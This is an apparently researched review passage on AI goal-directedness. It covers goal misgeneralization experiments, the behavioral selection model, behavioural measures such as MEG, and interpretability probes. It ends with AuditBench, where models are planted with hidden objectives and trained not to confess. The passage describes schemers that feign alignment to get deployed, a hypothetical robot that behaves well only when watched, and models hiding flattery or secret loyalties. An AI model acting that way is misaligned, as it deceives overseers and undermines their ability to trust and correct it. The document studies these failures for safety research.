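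In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random. When later tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had rewarded seeking yellow things and seeking lines equally, so the choice was an error only if the engineers wanted the agent to seek lines.

In a third task, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them.

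An agent may pursue the intended goal in some situations and a different goal in others. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes and found that it went to the corner in some new mazes and to the cheese in others.

More variety in training can help even if it doesn't cover the whole range of the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same failure. But when they spread the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

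### How much variety is enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue a substitute goal perfectly there and still do badly by the intended one. The paper proves that if such levels are rare enough, a policy that pursues the substitute can come within any given margin of the best possible training score.

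Suppose the engineers move the courier robot's charger to a random cell in 3 per cent of training runs, and each run ends when the robot reaches the charger. The usual route passes through 8 of the 24 possible cells, so a corner-seeker that keeps to this route will still find the charger in a third of the runs where it has moved. It will miss the charger in only 2 per cent of all runs. If training stops once the robot scores within 2 per cent of perfect, it could therefore produce a corner-seeker.

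They proposed training on the levels where the agent's *regret* is highest. Regret is the difference between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. A corner-seeker has no regret on ordinary floors but a lot on the informative ones, so it would practise mainly on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose regret is below some small amount on every level comes within that amount of the best score on any mixture of levels. The proof requires a reward function that is still correct on the rare levels, and a way to find or build those levels.

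The share of levels that had to distinguish the intended goal from the substitute depended on the task. When the cheese was usually in the corner, standard training misgeneralized until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and the same was true of keys and chests. When the cheese usually sat on a dish that could act as the substitute goal, 1 per cent was enough. Regret-based training succeeded at 1 per cent in the corner task, but on keys and chests one regret-based method did worse than standard training because it misjudged the best possible score. The strongest version, which calculated that score exactly and made small changes to levels, succeeded at every proportion above zero that was tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, a method could succeed only if its changes could create some.

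Choosing layouts well matters after training too. Suppose that runs no longer end at the charger, so the engineers can see where the courier comes to rest, and that both kinds of seeker can go round an obstacle. The engineers can move the charger, add one obstacle, or both, but they can't put an obstacle in the starting cell or the north-east corner.

| Change | Possible layouts | Separate charger-seeker from corner-seeker | Separate corner-seeker from route-replayer | Separate all three |
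|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the charger | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Add an obstacle | 23 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Do both | 506 | 506 | 154 | 147 |

An obstacle stops the route-replayer only if it is in one of seven cells on the usual route. There are 154 layouts that have an obstacle in one of those cells and the charger moved as well. In seven of them the replayer happens to stop at the charger, which leaves 147 that separate all three hypotheses in one run. Engineers who made both changes at random would have a 29 per cent chance of picking one of these, but they could be certain of doing so if they considered the hypotheses first.

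### Selection on behaviour

Training on a wider range of levels eliminates some substitute goals, but the training signal still depends on what the agent does. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, built a general argument on this fact. They call any computation inside an AI that influences its actions a "cognitive pattern", and treat a motivation as a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. The core of the argument is as follows:

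1. Reinforcement learning strengthens a pattern if the actions it favours earn reward.
2. Motivations that lead to the same actions in training earn the same reward.
3. So the reward gives training no reason to strengthen one of these motivations more than another.
4. The same motivations may lead to very different actions after training.

Mallen and Shlegeris imagine an AI that writes code and earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that scores its work. Three kinds of motivation could lead it to earn the maximum reward. It might seek the reward itself, or something closely tied to it. It might have a long-term aim, such as making paperclips, and perform well because it needs to be deployed to achieve that aim. They call such an AI a schemer. Or it might have a collection of narrower drives, such as passing tests and writing the kind of code that the second model likes.

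The motivation the developers wanted may do worse than all three. If one of the tests is faulty and only incorrect code can pass it, an AI that tries to do what the developers intended will lose points, and training will favour the wrong motivation.

The argument doesn't imply that every motivation consistent with training is equally likely. Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred colour to shape although the reward favoured neither. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss several things that might make one such motivation more likely than another, including the text an AI learned from before reinforcement learning, and a tendency of training to favour simple or fast computations. They also mention a counting argument, which holds that schemers are more likely because so many different long-term aims would lead to scheming. One reader objected that such arguments prove nothing without an account of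 which computations neural networks tend to learn. That objection seems right, because the number of ways to have a property is weak evidence of how often training produces it.

The argument does not favour the internal position, even though it distinguishes motives that fit the same behaviour in training. These motives would lead to different behaviour in some situation, so an externalist who appeals to dispositions can distinguish them too. Mallen and Shlegeris also say that attributing a motivation is only a way to model an AI's inputs and outputs, and makes no claim that anything inside it is shaped like a motivation. Whichever position is right about what a goal is, the argument shows that a goal cannot be identified from the training record alone.

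Developers can go beyond that record by running what Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. An AI that seeks reward should accept, while a schemer has a reason to refuse, since accepting might prevent its deployment. Developers could also select AIs by what happens inside them, and the argument from behaviour doesn't apply to that kind of selection.

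Another limit of the model is that an AI's motives may depend on the order of events in training. For example, an AI that is penalised early for a crude form of cheating may never try a subtler form that would have been rewarded. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen adds that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection, which might be the main cause of its motivations.

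The problem extends beyond game-playing agents. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places goal misgeneralization alongside emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained further on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, misbehaves much more widely.

A system that can recognise a test is harder to study than Packard and McGaugh's rats. Suppose training produced a courier that seeks the charger whenever its camera detects an engineer and seeks the corner otherwise. If an engineer stood beside the floor during every run, the courier would behave like an ordinary charger-seeker on all 552 altered layouts.

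## Measures of goal-directedness computed from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a system has a goal and infers what it is. It would return a reward function even for a marble in a bowl. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and their collaborators have proposed several ways to measure whether behaviour is goal-directed, and how strongly. Their measures follow the approach of Holt's constant functions and the cyberneticists' torpedo, since each uses only what a system does, or would do, and what results from it.

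### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, whereas an agent chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. An observer works out how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system were a device (D) and if it were an agent (A), averaging over all the devices and agents the observer considers possible. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

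P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

The test case is a triangle that moves around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about 280 trillion rules. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and takes the shortest path to it, apart from some mistakes. The table gives −ln D for the device description and −ln A for the agent description, and the description with the lower number explains the triangle's path better.

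| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight trip, the gap makes "agent" about 940 times as probable as "device". The roundabout trip also favours "agent", because simple reactions would rarely carry the triangle to a balloon so hard to reach. The calculation gives a 92 per cent probability that the random path is a device's, but neither description explains that path well, and the calculation has no third option.

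On another path, the triangle sets off towards one balloon and then turns back for a different one. The device description scores 64.5, while agents that stick to one goal score 92.1. Lower scores mean a better fit, so the triangle looks like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals now and then, the agent score for the same moves fell to 30.3, so the triangle looked like an agent.

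A purely reactive system can also count as an agent. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing it as a device requires listing a huge number of weights, while the agent description, "it wants to win", is short. The courier robot with the lookup table might qualify for the same reason. But an observer with unlimited computing time could describe any agent as a device with a planner inside it, and this would be longer than the agent description only by the length of the planner's program. Orseau and colleagues suggested counting running time as well as length to distinguish the two descriptions.

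### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a method that considers only actual behaviour may classify a rock as an agent if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because it is perfectly suited to stopping the water. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock does not meet this criterion, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

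Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right, and 75 per cent of the time it ends up on that side. Otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, and choosing left gets it 30 per cent. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left, provided it has enough trials to learn about the new ice.

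The experimenter can also separate ends from means by making cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Offering Perry's ambitious man high office for nothing is the same kind of test.

The criterion excludes the thermostat for much the same reason as Perry did, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. Its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the cooler, however, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. They treat most trained policies the same way. If the engineers reverse the courier's motors, its finished policy will drive it the wrong way, but retraining would correct this, so the courier counts as an agent only together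 with its training program. Language models are a harder case, because a model with fixed weights might still adapt when told that its tools now work differently.

Kenton and colleagues proved that a series of such experiments correctly identifies every agent's decisions and goals under certain assumptions. The strongest assumptions are that the agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make all the changes required. The procedure fails when a person and a robot assistant share a goal, because it merges them into one agent.

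### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The measure is a matter of degree because a yes-or-no criterion cannot rank a clumsy mouse against a skilful one.

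Knowing the goal is not enough to predict a choice, because the system may be good or bad at pursuing it. For each level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing else about the system. For a single choice, these policies have the form

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

where β stands for competence. At zero the policy is random, at high values it nearly always picks the best option, and at negative values it favours the worst. With *n* options, the score is

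MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P(choice) − ln(1/n)]

The average covers the choices that the system actually makes. When there are several decisions, the score adds up their terms.

Suppose an agent picks the better of two options 90 per cent of the time, and the options are worth 1 and −1. The best-fitting β is ln 3, or about 1.10, because it makes the predicted probability of the better option 0.9. The average log probability is then 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln ½ = −0.693 for random guessing. The agent's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.

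| How often it picks the better option | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The score measures the strength of the evidence for the best-fitting policy over random guessing. If an agent picks the better option in nine of ten choices, that record is about 40 times as probable under the best-fitting policy as under random guessing. An agent that picks the better option only 10 per cent of the time gets the same score, because it is just as predictable. Such an agent is a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-planner. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such agents a negative score, but they keep the simpler version.

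For tasks with many steps, the calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a value of β and compute the matching policy, working backwards from the last step.
2. Compare the average reward of this policy with that of the real system.
3. Raise β if the real system earns more, and lower it if the real system earns less.
4. Repeat until the two earn the same, then compare the policy's predictions with random guessing.

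In the example, the agent and the policy with β = ln 3 both earn 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If the goal is unknown, the program also adjusts a neural network that assigns a value to each state. This search can get stuck on a poor candidate, so its result is only a lower bound.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a four-by-ten grid with a cliff between the start and the goal, and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the edge. The best policy scored 37.8 for the true reward. When the program had to find the goal, the policy averaged 34.3, so the search falls short in practice. Enlarging the goal from one square to three cut the score for the true reward to 16.8. They explain that many policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The score rose again to 18.9 with four squares, which this explanation doesn't predict. With the goal unknown,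 scores stayed above 32 throughout, because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicts that behaviour well.

Policies that moved at random 10 per cent of the time scored 2.4 for the true reward, but 26.1 when the program could search for another goal. The cliff is probably the reason. Under the model, a competent agent avoids serious mistakes more than minor ones, but these policies made mistakes regardless of how serious they were. A low score can therefore mean that a system makes mistakes of a kind the model does not predict.

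The choice of outcomes matters even more. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of performing those actions, so measuring a language model's directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless. The score also depends on where the observer watches the system. On the courier's ordinary runs, the charger and the corner must score the same. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in Kenton and colleagues' experiments might separate true goals from spurious ones. They also see advantages in examining a network's internals, on which other researchers have trained classifiers.

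### Willingness and ability

A measure based on performance confuses having an ability with using it, the difference that McDougall illustrated with nursery rhymes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score is

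GD = (actual − random) / (capable − random)

"Actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the result of acting at random, and "capable" is what the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. A weak model can therefore score 1 by using all the ability it has.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. Two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 centimetres high on average. If a model's measuring skill would let it average 17 centimetres but it averages 16, its score is 0.5.

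Everitt and colleagues measured a model's capabilities by testing it on each part of the task separately. For example, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build if it measured that carefully every time. The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers while 20 per cent of actions went wrong and passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks.

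Most models did not use their full abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured blocks significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Two of its readings differed by 0.12 centimetres, far less than the usual measurement error. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to given specifications but no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

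The Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation than when they were given the whole task, so long conversations were not the main cause of the gap. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If the model makes little effort on either, the method will underestimate its capability and score its goal-directedness too high. A low score may come from a competing goal. For example, Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

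Arghal and colleagues tested a language model on a grid where it needed a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key on 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. These moves would lower a score for reaching the exit, but the score would not show that most of them led towards a competing target.

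### Mice, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard test such measures, mainly MEG, on a series of awkward cases. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as it can. They conclude that an unqualified behavioural definition would make every system goal-directed towards things it cannot affect. MEG avoids this result, because MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is zero whenever a system's choices cannot influence the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in that maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. Testing whether the mouse is looking for cheese requires putting cheese in the maze, just as testing Holt's boy would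 require stocking the pond.

The next case replaces the mouse with a stone. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the same proof may deal with this case. The stone also fails Kenton and colleagues' test because it never adapts. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that measuring capability separately might help too, but a stone can do no better than random, so Everitt and colleagues' formula gives zero divided by zero.

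In a third maze, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the proof covers this case, because the mouse's choices still lead through different states. But the definition of MEG implies a score of zero here, because if all policies do equally well, the hypothesis that the mouse wants to reach the hole predicts its behaviour no better than a random guess. An observer might get a positive score by supposing a different goal, such as entering the hole from the left.

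Granularity is harder to deal with. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their scores depend on which variables the observer chooses. One of their theorems shows that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. The courier robot can fill its battery only by reaching the charger, so it will always score at least as high for reaching the charger as for having a full battery. Kenton and colleagues' method can do better. The engineers could keep the battery full wherever the robot goes and see whether it still adapts its route to reach the charger, but they would first have to think of the battery as a possible goal.

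In the last case, two mice smell the cheese, observe each other's decisions and move simultaneously. Each decision then depends on the other, and MEG's causal diagrams do not allow such loops. Rajcic and Søgaard note that game theory can handle them, but that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The example is not quite coherent, because a mouse can't respond to a move made at the same moment as its own. Dividing time into smaller steps would remove the loop, but the main difficulty would remain, because each mouse's best move depends on how the other will react. MacDermott and colleagues have no answer to that. Kenton and colleagues allow for several agents that each respond optimally to the others, but if the mice shared the cheese, their procedure would merge them into one agent.

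Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to put AI agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without trying to define the agents' goals. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody had thought to score. But an observer who reports that an agent persisted still has to say what it was trying to do, so the problem of granularity returns.

### Relative to what?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of arbitrary commitments that the observer brings. One commitment is where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings, since nearly every agent allows several plausible boundaries. Another is what counts as the source of the system's actions. The paper argues that in some cases there are two plausible sets of causal variables, and the system qualifies as an agent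 under one set but not the other.

The measures provide examples of both. The courier is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' criterion, but it becomes part of one when the boundary includes its training program. MacDermott and colleagues show that the same procedure finds an agent in a model of a mouse if the model has separate variables for how its parts work, but finds none in a model of the same mouse without those variables. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a goal also depends on the variables in the model. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position becomes the goal instead.

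The measures can still be useful, because once an observer has fixed the boundary, the outcomes and the range of situations, the system's behaviour determines the score. A mouse that chooses at random will not score 0.37 for cheese, whatever the observer prefers. Similarly, a car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but its speed relative to the road is still a fact.

"Arbitrary" is also too strong for some of these choices. Orseau's observers disagreed about the triangle that changed direction, but the one who allowed for changes of goal gave its path a far higher probability. They could test their assumptions again on the triangle's next trip. The choice of boundary is different, because the courier alone and the courier with its training program are two systems, and the answers for them can differ without either being wrong.

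Nobody has a general rule for converting goal-directedness scores from one setting to another, whereas physicists can convert speeds between frames of reference. A score of 0.37 for a choice between two options is little guide to how a system would score on a grid. A company that tracks goal-directedness across versions of its model would therefore have to keep the tasks, the candidate goals and the system boundary the same. Otherwise, the score could change when the model's goals had not.

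## Evidence of goals inside trained networks

Behavioural measures can show that a goal predicts what a network does, but not whether anything inside the network corresponds to that goal. Researchers can look for an internal counterpart more thoroughly in a network than Packard and McGaugh could in a rat, because they can record every number in a running network and overwrite any of them.

These numbers are either *weights* or *activations*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The network computes new activations from each input, in a series of stages called layers.

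### What would count as finding a goal

A governing propensity stays active through a series of acts and selects among them. To find one in a network, researchers would need an internal state that meets three conditions:

1. It carries the goal, so it would be different if the goal were different.
2. It persists while the means vary.
3. Altering it redirects the network towards another outcome.

The third condition is easy to misjudge. Heating a thermostat's thermometer with a match shuts off the furnace, and so does turning down the dial, but only the dial changes the target temperature. Someone unfamiliar with thermostats might mistake the thermometer for the dial. The same mistake is possible with networks, because a change in behaviour may come from altering either a network's information about its surroundings or its goal.

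### Reading a state and changing it

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. A linear probe has a list of numbers *w* for each possible answer. It multiplies each activation by the corresponding number, adds up the results, and predicts the answer with the highest total. Suppose the courier robot's network has two activations, 2 and 1, and the probe's lists are (1, −1) for "about to turn left" and (0, 3) for "about to turn right". The totals are 1 for left and 3 for right, so the probe predicts a right turn.

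Researchers can also use the same lists to change the activations. Adding the list for "left" changes the activations to 3 and 0, which makes the totals 3 for left and 0 for right. If the rest of the network uses this information, the robot should now turn left. If it still turns right, the probe was detecting information that the network does not use, at least not at that point.

A network can easily contain information that it doesn't use. If a corner-seeking courier robot has a camera that captures the charger, a probe may well recover the charger's position from the robot's activations, even though the robot will drive to the corner wherever the charger is. A powerful probe might also work out an answer that the network never computed, so researchers keep probes small or compare them with probes trained on only the raw input.

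Arghal and colleagues encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from activations in a middle layer. It identified the contents of about 70 per cent of cells, and its top prediction for the goal's location was on average less than two steps off. They then copied in activations from a run where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This had no effect on the model's moves when done in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probe had worked.

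Copying the activations worked only when done in every layer at once, either at the symbols describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. Neither result is very informative, because replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing them all just before the answer is almost the same as replacing the answer.

Arghal and colleagues also used the reconstructed grids to interpret the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model often pursued the goal with a faulty picture of where things were. This could help to distinguish a model that lacks ability from one that lacks a goal. But two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal, so some of this agreement is probably chance. Overall,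 the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did.

### Moving the cheese from inside

Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues had more success with one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which they describe in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes, three distances predicted whether the network would go to the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. One of these was the distance from the cheese to the point where the route to it split from the route to the top-right corner.

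About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each 16 by 16 and roughly matching the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels with high values at the cheese's location. They then replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The network's preferred move where the routes split changed in 11 per cent of cases if the cheese was in the same place in the other maze, and in 40 per cent if it was in a different place.

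The researchers could also redirect the network by setting just one of 32,768 activations to 5.5, which often sent it to the matching part of the maze, even past real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking the cheese.

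This is strong evidence that the network uses these channels, but they seem to be more like the thermometer than the dial. They register where the cheese is, and editing them makes the network act as if the cheese were elsewhere. In another experiment that supports this, Mini and colleagues recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the network go for the cheese less often, but adding it did not make the network seek cheese more. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Whatever makes the network approach cheese, rather than ignore or avoid it, presumably lies in the weights that turn the cheese's location into moves.

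The channels also do not show persistence, because the network chooses each move from the current picture and computes the cheese's location afresh every time. The location stays in the channels from one move to the next only because the cheese stays in the picture.

### Plans in Sokoban

A network with a memory is a better place to look for a lasting state. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

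Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban with no built-in procedure for simulating future moves. They took "a behaviourist approach" and tested for three signs of planning: generalising to new layouts, learning from little data, and performing better with more computing time. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 84 per cent for a system designed to simulate future moves. It also solved considerably more levels when given extra computing time before its first move. Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. On Block's view, the answer would depend on how the network produces its behaviour.

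In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design. They trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off a given square and, if so, in which direction it would push the next one. The probes used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, but did far better than probes given the board itself. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps, these routes became more accurate as the network kept computing.

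They then edited the plans in levels they had designed with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's list for "never" on the short route and its list for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used lists of the same size from untrained probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's own route: trained probe | Agent's own route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
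|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control was necessary because edits based on untrained probes still sent the agent along the long route about 30 per cent of the time, and this rate varied widely from one probe to another. So a single edit that changes behaviour is poor evidence that the researchers understood what they edited.

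In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) were able to read another Sokoban network's plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that store paths. In many of these, a high value on a square represents a propensity to move, or to push a box, in a particular direction from there. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps, so that the network had to rely on the current board, reduced its success rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The network therefore depends on plans that last from one move to the next. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, some channels store the second push until the first is over.

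They also found that the network plans by growing paths from the boxes and targets, one square at a time. An obstacle produces a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps, so another path can grow instead. When two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. This resembles how Tolman's man in the burning hotel tried out exits in his mind.

In every edit that Bush and colleagues counted as a success, however, the agent still solved the level, so the edit had changed its route to the goal but not the goal itself. This is good evidence that something in the network keeps directing the agent to the targets while its plans change. The source is probably the weights that start paths at boxes and targets. To test whether it meets the third condition, researchers would have to alter those weights so that paths started from, say, the corners of the room,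 and see whether the agent then delivered boxes to the corners. Even then, the goal would be more like an instinct that is always active than like hunger, which comes and goes, because the weights are the same on every level.

### Classifying networks by their internals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness without identifying a particular goal. They compared two ways of producing a policy, one of which should yield more goal-directed policies than the other. For example, one policy might be the best for some randomly chosen reward function, while the other is a set of random moves. If a classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from the more goal-directed source, and both sources were equally likely beforehand, the policy's score is

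G = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 0.8 therefore gives a score of 4.

The first test used 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often. This feature describes behaviour, so the classifier did not need information about internals.

Xu and Rivera did use internal activations in their experiment on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) of a set of maths problems and others on a single random token from each problem. They considered single-token training similar to giving an agent a rare reward, which it has to look far ahead to earn. They then trained a classifier on the models' activations and used it to rank models trained on a different set of problems. It correctly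 placed models trained on one token first, ten tokens second and all tokens last.

This shows that the amount of feedback leaves a similar trace in the activations for two sets of maths problems, but not that the trace is a goal. All the copies were learning to continue the same kind of text, and nobody established independently that copies with less feedback pursued anything more persistently.

### Objections to looking inside

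Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such classifiers are bound to perform poorly because systems with entirely different internal workings can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks do not encode goals directly.

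The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that these classifiers could not identify goals from raw weights. A network's weights may be hard to interpret until it processes an input, which is why most researchers study activations. Separately trained networks can also work in similar ways. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels in four more Sokoban networks that were trained independently, although all had the same design.

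Another objection is that researchers can label an internal state only by its connection with behaviour. Bush and colleagues, for example, had to train their probes on records of what the agent went on to do, because nobody can say which way a box will leave a square until the agent has finished the level. An externalist might conclude that examining internal states is only an indirect way of studying behaviour.

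But researchers can use a label learned from behaviour to detect something that behaviour has not yet shown. Doctors first recognised measles by its rash, and a laboratory can now detect the virus before the rash appears. Similarly, a probe trained on completed levels can reveal a plan that the agent abandons before making a move. The objection does weaken claims about what a state represents, because the state's label can be only as precise as the behaviour researchers used to assign it.

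The problem of granularity therefore returns. Suppose the courier's engineers find an activation that is high whenever the charger is in view, and that editing it redirects the robot. The activation might represent this charger, any charger or any yellow box. To find out, they would have to show the robot other chargers and yellow boxes, much as they would in a behavioural test, though they would save some time because they could check the activation without waiting for the robot to drive anywhere. Rajcic and Søgaard add that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse may be looking for cheese while registering only that it wants something yellow, so nothing in its head would distinguish cheese from a lemon.

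A goal can also be spread across many parts of a network. If researchers disable one of the maze network's eleven cheese channels and nothing changes, the other ten may be compensating. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the edited state, just as a robot's failure to get around an obstacle is weak evidence that it has no goal.

### Searching for planted behaviour

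Researchers can partly avoid the problem of labels by planting a behaviour themselves and then asking someone else to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) used this method to audit a language model with a hidden objective. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues extended it to 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and trained it not to confess.

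The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one further tool at a time. Some tools gave access only to the model's text, while others let the auditor read or alter the model's activations. After each investigation the auditor made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Auditor's access | Success rate |
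|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the openings of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 per cent to an average of 46.9 per cent with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had undergone the weaker training against confession. The tools made little difference with models that had learned from example conversations. Part of the problem was that the auditor sometimes didn't use a helpful tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from its output.

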